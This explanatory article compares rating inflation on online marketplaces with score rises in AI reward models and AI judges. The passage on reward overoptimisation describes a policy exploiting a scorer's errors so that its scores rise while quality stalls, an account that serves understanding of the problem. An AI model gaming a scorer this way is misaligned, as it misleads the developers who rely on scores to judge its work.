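# Rating inflation on peer-to-peer platforms and in AI systems that score AI outputs

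## What a rating measures and why an average can rise

Rating inflation is a rise in scores caused by lower standards, so the same work earns a higher score than it would have some years earlier. College grades are the best-known suspected case. Economists have since looked for rating inflation on peer-to-peer platforms, websites where strangers hire, host or drive one another and then leave a score, usually out of five stars. On one large online labour market, the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85% in six years, according to *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020).

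Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, need far more scores than people can supply, so they now have other models score the answers. Those scores often rise too, but not obviously for the same reason.

### What goes into one rating

When a client gives a translator four stars, the rating depends on both how good the client thinks the translation is and how good the client thinks a translation must be to deserve four stars. Other people see the rating but not the opinion or the standard behind it.

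Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model voting on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. A visitor can prefer one answer, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. In their model, the visitor perceives the answers' quality as $q_a$ and $q_b$, and finds an answer acceptable if its perceived quality reaches a threshold $r$. The visitor votes "both are bad" when $q_a$ and $q_b$ both fall below $r$. The voting records include neither perceived quality nor the threshold, so a growing share of these votes could mean worse answers or a higher threshold. It could also mean that visitors read more closely and notice flaws they used to miss, which lowers the perceived quality of an answer that hasn't changed.

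Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, has an older formula for the same problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to language models that label hate speech, but it carries over to the quality of work. Take the odds that rater $j$ gives item $n$ the mark $k$ rather than the next mark down, $k-1$, on question $i$. The many-facet Rasch model sets the logarithm of those odds equal to

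$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the quality of the item, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the question, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the rater and $\tau_k$ the height of the step from one mark to the next. Quality enters with a plus and severity with a minus, so one unit more quality and one unit less severity have exactly the same effect on the marks. Overlap can separate them: if several raters mark the same items, the severe ones stand out. But suppose all the raters relax by the same amount between one year and the next, and all the items in the second year are new. Then no arrangement of the marks alone can distinguish milder raters from better items.

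### Four sources of a score rise

A score rise is any increase in the average score over time, whatever its cause. Filippas and colleagues consider two broad reasons for a score rise: raters are more satisfied, or they have lowered their standards. Dividing these reasons further helps when analyzing AI scoring. For example, the average rating of translators on a platform might rise from three stars to four over a few years.

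Translators' average rating may rise because their work has improved. For example, they might have left six errors on a page in the past and leave two now, while a client today would still give a six-error page three stars. The part of a rise in scores that comes from better work is a quality gain.

Rating inflation is the part of a rise in the average that comes from clients giving higher ratings to work of the same quality. For example, translators may still leave six errors on a page, but clients who once gave such a page three stars now give it four.

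A third possibility is that nobody has changed at all. Say strict clients always give two stars and easygoing clients always give five. If two thirds of the clients are strict, the average is three; if only one third are, it is four. This is a composition change, a shift in the average because the mix of raters or of rated items is different. The mix of items matters in the same way: when weak translators leave the platform, the average goes up although no individual translator has improved. (Filippas and colleagues count such departures among the improvements in the market, which makes sense from the client's side, since the client does meet better translators.)

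The last source is reward overoptimisation, in which outputs adapt to the errors of an unchanged scorer, so that scores rise while quality stalls or falls. For example, a program that replaces the clients as scorer might wrongly add a star to any translation with footnotes. Once the translators find out, they add footnotes everywhere, and the average rises from three to four although the translations are no better and more cluttered. The term comes from research on training language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" for the point at which pushing up the score from a fixed, learned scorer begins to harm what the score was meant to measure. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

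People call both rating inflation and overoptimisation "inflated scores", but rating inflation is a loosening of the standard, while overoptimisation is a change in the work that raises its score under the same standard without making it better. Scoring an old translation again exposes rating inflation, because a page that used to get three stars now gets four. It doesn't expose overoptimisation, because the program still gives the old page three stars, just as it would if newer translations had really improved.

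Several sources can act at once, and they can cancel. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, so here standards went up, the reverse of inflation. Over the whole site the share barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models on offer had improved so much in the meantime. A nearly flat average hid two large changes. A different crowd of voters can't be the full explanation either: votes from the same identifier also became harsher, by 1.9 percentage points a month. (The identifier comes from a network address, so it stands for a person only roughly.)

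### Leniency is a level, inflation is a change

Ratings are inflated when the scores given for the same quality of work rise over time. A client who has always given everyone five stars is lenient, because the scores are too high at any given moment, but hasn't inflated them. An examiner whose mark for the same essay gradually rises from two to three over a decade has inflated their marks, though three may still be too low.

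Showing leniency requires an outside standard for what the score should be, and Filippas and colleagues point out that a marketplace offers no ground truth for what its scores should look like at any one time. To show inflation, a study needs scores from at least two dates. The literature on AI uses the two terms loosely. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), for instance, is about leniency in models that rate search results as more relevant than human assessors do.

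The usual check on an AI scorer is whether its scores rise and fall with human scores, but scorers that do equally well on this check can differ greatly in how high they score on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. All twelve correlated with the human marks about equally, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and mildest models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Correlation can't detect this difference because adding a constant to every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. The human marks came from practice-essay websites and are a somewhat shaky standard, which limits conclusions about which models are too lenient, but the 219-point difference doesn't depend on the human marks.

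A high average also makes change harder to measure. Once most scores are at the top of the scale, good and very good work receive the same score. This is called saturation, and it means that standards can keep falling while the average barely rises.

### How AI systems score answers

The policy is the model that developers are training to produce high-scoring answers. The scorer is usually a reward model or an AI judge.

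A reward model is a model trained on human or AI preferences that gives an answer a number. Developers typically make one by taking a language model and altering it to output a single score in place of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the standard recipe. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Nobody has to decide how many points either answer deserves. The training then assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer $a$ is preferred to answer $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

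$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, about 73% if it leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs. The penalty for a pair is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

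Developers then use the scores to train the policy. The policy answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This kind of preference training is designed to raise the average score, so a rise is expected.

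Best-of-N sampling raises scores without further training. The policy writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Lambert illustrates a close relative of this method with a toy table of rewards for five questions with four answers each. The twenty scores average 0.51, and the best score for each question averages 0.76. How much of that difference reflects better answers depends on the scorer, because picking the maximum also favours answers that the scorer happens to overrate.

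An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare outputs, often with written reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: scoring one answer, say from 1 to 10; comparing two answers and picking the better one; and scoring an answer with a reference answer beside it. Comparison is the usual way to collect preferences, while scoring single answers suits uses that need a meaningful score for each answer, such as educational feedback, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes.

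Average scores can inflate when a judge scores answers one at a time, because the judge can give every answer a 9. If the judge instead compares answers in pairs and every comparison has one winner and one loser, the average win rate over all contestants is always 50%, even if the judge's standards change. Some contestants' win rates can rise only if others' fall, unless they are measured against a fixed opponent. The Arena votes fit this. In 2024, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs increased, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

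A reference-free judge gets the answer to rate but no known correct answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge and is somewhat less accurate. In an experiment in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models rated single answers from 1 to 5, and the higher-rated answer of each pair counted as the preferred one. These preferences matched the human choice 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one. Where answers are right or wrong, the key measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, because training rewards a model for each kind of wrong answer the judge accepts.

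The same AI judge may also score a model in both training and testing. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small model on 1,204 health questions, with an AI judge computing the rewards from automatically written checklists. It then tested the model on 500 other questions, using checklists written by experts. The same judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, applied the checklists both times, so an error in its scoring could in principle raise both the training score and the test score.

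### Four settings for an AI scorer

Nobody can keep a human rater unchanged for six years, but it is often possible to know what changed in software and when. The possible causes of a rise in scores depend on what changed and when.

In the simplest case, the scorer's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instructions and settings stay the same, and it receives each answer without any history. Most reward models work this way during a single training run. If such a scorer's average rating rises, the answers have changed.

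A scorer may instead see its earlier scores. For example, an AI judge might give a draft 6 out of 10, then receive the revision along with the draft, its own comments and the 6. The judge's weights are the same, but it might have given the revision a different score without the earlier material in its input.

Developers also retrain or replace the scorer, sometimes without the users' knowledge, since many judges run on a vendor's servers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reconstructs one replacement, from version 3.1 to version 3.2 of the model Mistral-Small, in which the prompts and the threshold stayed the same. The new version gave 93% of the proposals an identical score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call the resulting problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity": a score has moved, and the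 reason can't be determined from accuracy figures alone. One tool for finding the reason is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels that the current judge scores again at intervals. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses the fact that a change in the product's quality can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the judge.

The fourth setting is a changing mix of scorers, as when a conference adds AI reviews to human ones. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares the two on a four-point scale. People gave the lowest or highest mark in about 17% of 72 reviews, while twenty AI models did so in 2 of 475. As the share of AI reviews grows, extreme marks become rarer and the average can shift, even if every reviewer marks as before.

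In which of these settings does the same answer earn a higher score over time? Where it does, is the cause similar to what leads human raters to give higher scores?

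## How far ratings rose on peer-to-peer platforms

The median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback, and a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%. Nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 earned the driver five stars. Filippas and colleagues quote the eBay and Uber figures from earlier research. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) cites a figure of almost 95% for the share of Airbnb properties with 4.5 or 5 stars.

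Each of these figures was measured at a single point in time, so none can show inflation. Filippas and colleagues obtained many years of ratings from a large online labour market, where ratings had started out much lower.

### One labour market, 2007 to 2016

Employers on this platform hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer rates the worker from one to five stars on six criteria. Skills and quality of work count for 20% each, and availability, keeping to the schedule, communication and cooperation count for 15% each. The worker also rates the employer, but neither sees the other's rating until both have rated or fourteen days have passed, so neither can retaliate for a bad rating with their own. About 82% of employers left a rating.

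At the beginning of 2007 the average rating was 3.74 stars. By May 2016 it was 4.85. Nearly half of the increase, 0.53 stars, came in 2007 alone. The share of contracts with a perfect score went from 33% to 85%, and ratings of three stars or less, once quite common, had almost vanished. (The introduction to the 2020 draft of the study puts the change in perfect scores at six years. Its data section gives the same two percentages for the start and end of the whole period, which is more than nine.)

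Since 85% of contracts receive the maximum rating, the scale is close to saturation. Filippas and colleagues tried to estimate how much information was lost as a result. For each quarter, they split the variation in ratings into consistent differences between workers and noise. The share that was noise rose from 32% to 70%. This calculation assumes that the spread of workers' abilities stayed the same. If the weakest workers left and those who remained were more alike, the noise share would also rise, even if raters were as careful as before.

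High ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions the ratings identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This is presumably because a rare complaint stands out when almost all other sellers get praise.

Filippas and colleagues also obtained ratings over time from four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site in four American and European cities, a site for short-term rentals of a durable good, and a local services site in six American cities. Average ratings rose in all four, but only by tenths of a star. Where the averages are available, they were already about 4.5 stars or more when the records began, which left little room to rise.

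Scores rose in all four cases, but the rise alone doesn't show whether standards fell. Only the labour market had records detailed enough to separate rating inflation from a gain in quality.

### Finding a second measure of satisfaction

Economists who measure price inflation have a similar problem, since a product may cost more because it has become better. They usually track the price of a basket of ordinary goods, assuming that a loaf of bread, for example, is worth about the same to a buyer in 2000 and in 2020. A labour market has no equivalent to these goods, because every contract is different and no type of contract is sure to please employers equally in 2007 and 2016.

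Filippas and colleagues looked for a second sign of how satisfied each employer was, one that they expected to inflate less than stars. Another approach would be to subtract the effect of every improvement on the platform, such as better search tools, better workers and lower prices, but a list of those improvements is never complete.

Suppose the number of stars $s$ an employer gives and the employer's other feedback $a$, such as a written review, both depend on the employer's satisfaction $u$, which nobody can observe. The researchers use data from an early period to estimate $\hat s(a)$, the average number of stars that went with each kind of feedback. They then apply the same function to feedback from later years. If "good work, a bit late" went with an average of 4 stars in the early period and 4.6 stars later, the extra 0.6 counts as inflation.

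Let $\tau$ be the number of stars that lower standards add to a later rating $s'$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the function overpredicts the stars that the old standard would have produced. Averaged over the later contracts,

$$E[s'] - E[\hat s(a)] = E[\tau] - E[\varepsilon].$$

The left side is the measured excess. Improvements in the work should cancel out, because a more satisfied employer gives more stars and writes a warmer review. If the reviews inflate too, the function predicts too many stars, $\varepsilon$ is positive, and the measured excess is smaller than the true inflation, so Filippas and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds. But they are lower bounds only if $\varepsilon$ isn't negative on average, because the measured excess overstates inflation when the function predicts too few stars.

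### Private ratings fell while public ratings rose

The platform supplied one such measure when it began asking employers for a private rating after each contract. It told them that neither workers nor other employers would see the rating. It originally asked whether they would hire the same worker again for a similar project, and about 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". In the same period, fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less.

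Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 29.1% gave one star publicly, but 28.4% gave four or more. Hardly any employers gave a bad public rating after a good private one. Many public ratings were therefore higher than the employer's private opinion justified, which is evidence of leniency.

A later version of the question provides evidence of change. From June 2014, it asked employers how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average of these private ratings fell, while the average public rating for the same contracts rose slightly. Their changes since June differed by 3.5 percentage points. Greater satisfaction can't explain this difference, because it would have raised both averages.

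Filippas and colleagues checked some other explanations. Employers seem to have understood the private scale, since the reasons they ticked matched their scores. The share of employers who answered the private question averaged about 81% and showed no trend. Public ratings also didn't jump when the private question appeared, as they might have if employers had moved their complaints from public to private feedback.

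None of these checks directly rules out that employers became stricter in private. This is plausible, since visitors to Chatbot Arena became harsher about models that hadn't changed. But employers would then have applied the stricter standard only where workers couldn't see it, so public ratings would still have become more generous relative to private ones. The greater limitation is that the nine-month period, when the public average was already around 4.8, provides little evidence about the steep climb of 2007.

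### Written reviews improved less than stars

Written reviews go back to the platform's early years. Filippas and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to inflate less than star ratings. A worker can complain about a missing star more easily than about a lukewarm tone. The platform also doesn't average the written reviews, and employers comparing candidates see the average star rating first.

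The researchers trained a model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter to predict how many stars an employer gave from the text of the review. The model uses each review's words and two- and three-word phrases, giving less weight to those that appear in many reviews. The researchers then ran it on the reviews from every later quarter to estimate how many stars employers in the first quarter would have given with similarly worded reviews.

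The actual average in this comparison went from 3.96 to 4.86 stars. The predicted average reached only 4.25. The share of the rise due to inflation is therefore

$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} = \frac{0.61}{0.90} \approx 68\%.$$

Filippas and colleagues give 67.7%, presumably from unrounded averages. The other 0.29 stars go with warmer reviews, so they may reflect a quality gain. (The starting figure is 3.96 here and 3.74 earlier probably because this comparison uses quarterly averages, and perhaps only contracts with a written review, which tend to have more stars. The draft also dates the 3.96 to early 2006 in one place, although the chart starts in 2007.)

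A model trained on a single quarter could have learned something peculiar to that quarter, so the researchers trained another on 10,555 reviews from the middle of the period. It predicted more stars for the earliest reviews than employers had given, as one would expect if early employers were stricter. For the end of the period it predicted 4.71 stars. The researchers subtracted 0.36 stars from every prediction so that predicted and actual ratings started at the same level, which lowered the final prediction to 4.35. On this estimate, inflation accounts for 0.51 of the 0.90-star rise, or 56.6% when calculated from unrounded figures.

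### The same sentence earns more stars

Filippas and colleagues also measured the change without a predictive model. They took sentences that appear word for word in reviews from both 2008 and 2015 and compared the average star ratings given with them in each year. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The averages also rose for the other common complaints the researchers plotted ("unresponsive", "would not hire again", "would not recommend") and for common praise such as "good job" and "highly recommended".

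Star ratings rose both for reviews with praise and for reviews with complaints, which fits lower standards for stars better than a change in how employers used words. If employers in 2015 wrote "terrible" about smaller faults, reviews with that word would have more stars. But "good job" should then have become easier to earn or stayed the same, so reviews with that phrase should not have gained stars unless employers had become more grudging in everything they wrote.

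Another difficulty is that employers with very different experiences can use the same phrase. Suppose half of the employers who write "thank you" are delighted and give five stars, and the other half are lukewarm and give three, so the average is four. If the work improves and three quarters of them are delighted, the average rises to 4.5, although no employer has lowered their standards. This could explain some of the rise for polite phrases. It can hardly explain a whole extra star for "terrible", since few delighted employers use that word.

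### How much of the rise was inflation

The estimated share of the rise in ratings due to lower standards has changed considerably between versions of the study. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) gave a figure of at least 35 to 45%. The 2020 version gave 67.7% using one training period and 56.6% using another, and an undated set of slides by Filippas and colleagues gives "at least 50%". The abstract of their 2022 article in *Marketing Science* attributes "much of" the increase to inflation and gives no percentage.

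In *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Filippas said that ratings rise and "it's not because people are more satisfied with what they receive". The 2020 draft supports a weaker claim, since reviews also became more positive, by enough to account for about a third of the increase in ratings.

Inflation's true share of the rise could be higher than these estimates if written praise has inflated as well. There is some sign that it has, since written reviews became more positive in the months when private ratings fell. One employer called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If employers now write "great" about work they would once have called "good", some of the 0.29 stars that look like a quality gain are also inflation.

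Inflation's share of the rise could also be lower, because predictions change less than satisfaction does when the wording of a review is only a rough guide to satisfaction. A model trained when half of the people who wrote "thank you" were delighted will keep predicting four stars for that phrase, even if the work improves and the average becomes 4.5. The method then counts the extra half star as inflation. If the predictions captured only half of a real improvement, that improvement would be worth 0.58 stars instead of 0.29, and inflation would account for 0.32 of the 0.90 stars, or about 36%.

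Training the model on a later period doesn't remove this problem, because it then predicts too many stars for the early reviews, which again makes the predicted rise too small. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each level of satisfaction has its own value on the second measure. They found similar results with other algorithms, but all of these algorithms start from the same short reviews.

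Inflation probably explains a substantial part of the rise, since reviews containing the word "terrible" came with an extra star and private ratings fell as public ones rose. The exact share is much less certain, and the method doesn't support a figure as precise as 67.7%.

### Did the raters or the contracts change?

Ratings could also rise because the mix of users or work changed, for example if strict employers left or the platform attracted more of the kinds of work that always get high ratings. The second-measure method accounts for some of these changes without further tests. If better workers join, employers write warmer reviews, and the predicted stars rise along with the actual ones. But if easygoing employers replace strict ones, the same wording comes with more stars, and the method counts this as inflation even though no employer has lowered their standards.

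To look for such changes, Filippas and colleagues redrew the curve of average ratings for ten subsets of contracts:

| What might have changed | Subsets of contracts |
| --- | --- |
| Experience of employers | An employer's first contract; employers with more than four earlier contracts |
| Experience of workers | A worker's first contract; workers with more than four earlier contracts |
| Employers returning to workers they like | First contract between the two; later contracts between the same two |
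| Type of work | Under $100; over $1,000; each of the two most common tasks |

Ratings rose in a similar way in all ten. Ratings on repeat contracts started higher, as expected if employers rehire workers they like, but they rose too. Repeat business with favourites is unlikely to explain the increases on the other marketplaces, because travellers rarely return to the same host and the services site assigns a nearby provider itself.

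The subsets leave some doubt about whether later employers were simply more generous raters. To check, the researchers took everyone who left feedback in January and February 2009 and calculated how many stars each had given above or below the text model's prediction. They then looked at which employers in this group were also active in other months. If strict employers had been dropping out, those in the group who were still active in later years would have been the more generous ones. If generous employers had been joining, those who were already active in earlier years would have been stricter. The researchers found no trend in either direction, and got the same result when they started from other months.

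Employers who leave no feedback are another possible source of bias. In the 2017 version, Filippas and colleagues found that employers with a bad private opinion of a worker were far more likely to leave no public feedback. Their silence raises the public average, and would raise it further if more and more of them stayed silent. But an employer who leaves neither stars nor text is missing from both the predicted and the actual ratings, so this silence should raise both together. About 79% of the employers who gave stars also wrote something, and that share did not change systematically over time.

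Individual reviewers may also change as they gain experience. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of one platform's reviewers, describes them as inflating ratings little at first, then more, and then becoming candid again as veterans. If many reviewers entered the more inflationary phase at once, a platform's average rating would rise. That can't be the main explanation for the rise in the labour market, because employers rating their first worker there also became more generous over the years.

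Fake reviews can also raise average ratings. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the empirical research, includes them among the strategic actions of sellers, one of five main sources of bias. They are a less likely explanation here because buying a good reputation with them would be expensive. Only an employer who has completed a contract can rate the worker, and expensive contracts count more toward the worker's overall score.

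### Products whose ratings fall, and wines whose ratings rise

Ratings don't rise everywhere. Studies of Amazon found that a product's average rating tends to fall after its release. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, attribute this to differences between early and later buyers. An author's fans buy a new book first and like it more than later readers do. If 100 fans give five stars and the next 400 readers give three, the average falls from 5 to 3.4 only because the composition of raters has changed.

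Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, separated the effect of time on a book's ratings from the effect of accumulating reviews. When they controlled for calendar date, they no longer found that ratings declined with time. But each review still tended to be lower than the one before, even after they controlled for differences between books and between reviewers. Less enthusiastic readers arriving later are therefore probably not the only reason for the decline. Godes and Silva suggest that many reviews by very different people are harder to learn from, so more readers buy a book that doesn't suit them.

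These results are compatible with the findings from the labour market, because the Amazon studies follow a product from its release, while Filippas and colleagues follow a whole platform from year to year. Ratings of each new book could fall over its lifetime even as the site's reviewers became more generous overall. Still, the falling ratings show that a rise isn't inevitable wherever people give stars. Filippas and colleagues expect inflation mainly where people rate other people, because of the harm a bad rating can cause.

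Wine does not fit that expectation well. Janssen and Ribar applied a similar text method to about 5.45 million English reviews on Vivino, a wine marketplace and app whose users rate bottles from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76. A separate measure of how positive the reviews sounded was also roughly flat.

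Janssen and Ribar trained their model on reviews from all years and gave it no dates, so it learned an average standard for the whole period. Its predictions were therefore too high for the early years and slightly too low by the end. The model predicted practically no rise in ratings, which avoids one weakness of the labour-market estimate, because a model that captures only half of an improvement should still predict some rise.

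They had expected experienced reviewers to resist inflation, since followers might notice if their standards slipped. They counted users with five or more followers as experts, a generous definition, and found that ratings from experts and other users rose by similar amounts. By yearly averages, experts' ratings rose by 0.20 stars and other users' by 0.15. Between January 2014 and December 2020, the increases were 0.22 and 0.25 stars, respectively.

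Part of the rise may come from how Janssen and Ribar gathered the data. They collected at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine. For a popular wine, those could all be recent, so the reviews from 2014 must come disproportionately from wines that few people rate. Janssen and Ribar also cite research in which more popular wines score higher on Vivino, so the average could have risen partly because the later reviews cover more popular wines. The review text stayed flat, which makes it less likely that these wines were better, but users may still have given them more stars because other users had.

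The rise on Vivino is also small, at 0.19 stars in six years, compared with more than one star in the labour market. But Vivino users rate wines, not people, so if their standards did fall, concern for the person being rated can't be the only reason that raters become more generous.

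## Why human raters lower their standards

An employer who gives a worker two stars makes it harder for that worker to find the next job. Filippas and colleagues argue that part of this harm comes back to the employer, and that this "reflected" cost is the root cause of rating inflation.

Some of the cost is trouble. The worker may complain, bad-mouth the employer or refuse to help with a small repair later, and other workers may avoid an employer known as a strict rater. The rest is guilt. In surveys by the platform, which the 2019 version of the study by Filippas and colleagues mentions, some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to harm the worker. (It isn't obvious that an AI judge bears any cost of this kind.)

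An employer's guilt and trouble over giving a bad rating can explain leniency, but Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why ratings keep rising. If a two-star rating had always caused the employer the same guilt and trouble, employers would have been equally lenient in 2007 and 2016. Filippas and colleagues explain the rise by arguing that the harm from a bad rating depends on the ratings that everyone else gives.

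### A market with two ratings

Filippas and colleagues express the argument in a small mathematical model. Employers and workers meet at random, and each worker produces either good work, worth 1 to the employer, or bad work, worth 0. High-quality workers produce good work with probability $q_H$, and low-quality workers do so with a smaller probability, $q_L$. The employer then rates the worker as good or bad. The worker's next employer uses this rating to estimate the expected value of the worker's output and pays that amount.

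Suppose half of the workers are high-quality and produce good work with probability $q_H = 0.8$, while the rest do so with probability $q_L = 0.2$. Half of all work is then good. If every employer rates honestly, 80% of the workers with a good rating are high-quality, so their expected output, and therefore their wage, is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Only 20% of the workers with a bad rating are high-quality, so their wage is 0.32. The wage penalty for a bad rating is therefore 0.36.

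Now suppose some employers give a good rating to bad work. Nobody gives a bad rating to good work, so a bad rating is as reliable a sign of bad work as before, and the wage after a bad rating stays at 0.32. But some workers with good ratings have done bad work, so the wage after a good rating falls. If no employer is honest, every worker gets a good rating, and the rating contains no information. The wage is then 0.5, the average output of all workers, and the penalty for a worker who did get a bad rating would be only 0.18.

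For any share $p$ of honest employers, the wage penalty is

$$\Delta w(p) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H - q_L)^2}{k - p k^2},$$

where $\theta$ is the share of high-quality workers and $k = \theta(1-q_H) + (1-\theta)(1-q_L)$ is the share of work that is bad. With the numbers above this comes to $0.09/(0.5 - 0.25p)$.

An employer who has received bad work weighs this penalty against the benefit of honesty, $b$. The benefit could be the satisfaction of telling the truth or a reputation as an accurate reviewer. Filippas and colleagues cite research covering 90 earlier studies in which people showed a strong preference for telling the truth. Employer $i$ feels a fraction $c_i$ of the worker's loss and gives a false good rating if

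$$b \le c_i \, \Delta w(p).$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and everyone else is honest, so the penalty is 0.36. An employer who feels half of the worker's loss loses 0.18, which is more than $b$, and so lies, while one who feels a fifth of it loses only 0.07 and tells the truth.

If the fractions $c_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.36 would leave only 28% of employers honest, since $0.1/0.36 \approx 0.28$. But the penalty wouldn't stay at 0.36 with so many employers lying. It would fall to about 0.21, at which 48% would prefer honesty. The market is in equilibrium when the share of honest employers produces a penalty at which exactly that share wants to be honest:

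$$p = \frac{b}{\Delta w(p)} = \frac{0.1\,(0.5 - 0.25p)}{0.09}, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.43.$$

At this point the penalty is 0.23. The half of all work that is good gets a good rating, and so does 57% of the bad work. Good ratings have risen from 50% to about 78% of the total, although the workers are no better or worse than before.

The result depends heavily on $b$. With everything else unchanged, the same calculation gives:

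| Benefit of honesty, $b$ | Honest employers | Wage penalty | Good ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 or more | 100% | 0.36 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 71% | 0.28 | 64% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.23 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 0.21 | 88% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.18 | 100% |

Filippas and colleagues think that $b$ is probably small, perhaps zero, and that universal lying is the likely outcome if employers are strategic and narrowly self-interested. In their data, however, more than 70% of the employers who privately ruled out rehiring a worker gave fewer than four stars in public. Some of those ratings were surely still kinder than the employer's real opinion, but a worker who did badly usually didn't get a perfect score.

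The model also implies that inflation should vary between platforms. An Uber passenger has just shared a car with the driver, whose income may depend on the score. A Yelp reviewer has less contact with a restaurant owner and may see the review as a service to other diners, so $c$ is lower and $b$ is higher. Filippas and colleagues therefore expect severe inflation on Uber and Airbnb and little on Yelp.

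### Why the rise slows down

The equilibrium describes only leniency. Inflation is the rise in ratings as the market moves toward that equilibrium. Filippas and colleagues model this process in an appendix, starting from a market in which everyone rates honestly. In each round, only the employers who have just received bad work reconsider how they rate.

In the example, half of the employers receive bad work in the first round. Of these, 72% care enough about the worker's loss to start lying, so the honest share drops from 100% to 64%. The penalty is now smaller, so fewer of the employers who reconsider in the next round choose to lie. If a random half reconsider each time, good ratings rise from 50% to 68%, then 75%, 77% and 78%, and stay there.

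Ratings in the labour market rose in this way, with nearly half of the total increase in 2007 alone. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because any rising average must slow down as it nears five stars. The model's rise can stop well short of the maximum, as it does here at 78%, whereas a ceiling would stop the rise only near the top. The market's actual average was 4.85 by 2016, which doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

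The climb in ratings also depends on the assumption that employers start out honest. The reflected cost exists from the platform's first day, so employers who understood it would be lenient immediately, and ratings would start near 78% and stay there. Ratings climb only if employers learn over time what a bad rating does.

Employers can't all learn the current standard from their own experience, since those rating their first worker also became more generous over the years. But a new employer in 2015 had probably looked through several candidates' profiles before hiring anyone, and nearly all of those would have shown averages close to five. From that, the employer could infer that four stars would be an insult. On this account, new employers learn the current standard from the ratings they see, and the ratings they give are then seen by later employers.

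### Does a bad rating become more harmful?

Filippas and colleagues describe the process as a spiral. As ratings inflate, the same low score, such as two stars, does more harm to the worker, so employers become more reluctant to give it and inflate their ratings further.

In their basic model, the wage penalty for a bad rating shrinks from 0.36 towards 0.18 as more raters lie, because a good rating loses value while a bad rating keeps its value. The shrinking penalty stops the inflation, which could spiral only if the penalty grew.

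A second part of the appendix addresses this by adding terrible work, which actually harms the employer. Only low-quality workers produce it, and employers always report it honestly, however guilty they feel. They may still lie about work that is merely bad. As more of them do, a growing share of the remaining bad ratings comes from terrible work, so in this version a bad rating does make a worker look worse and become more damaging.

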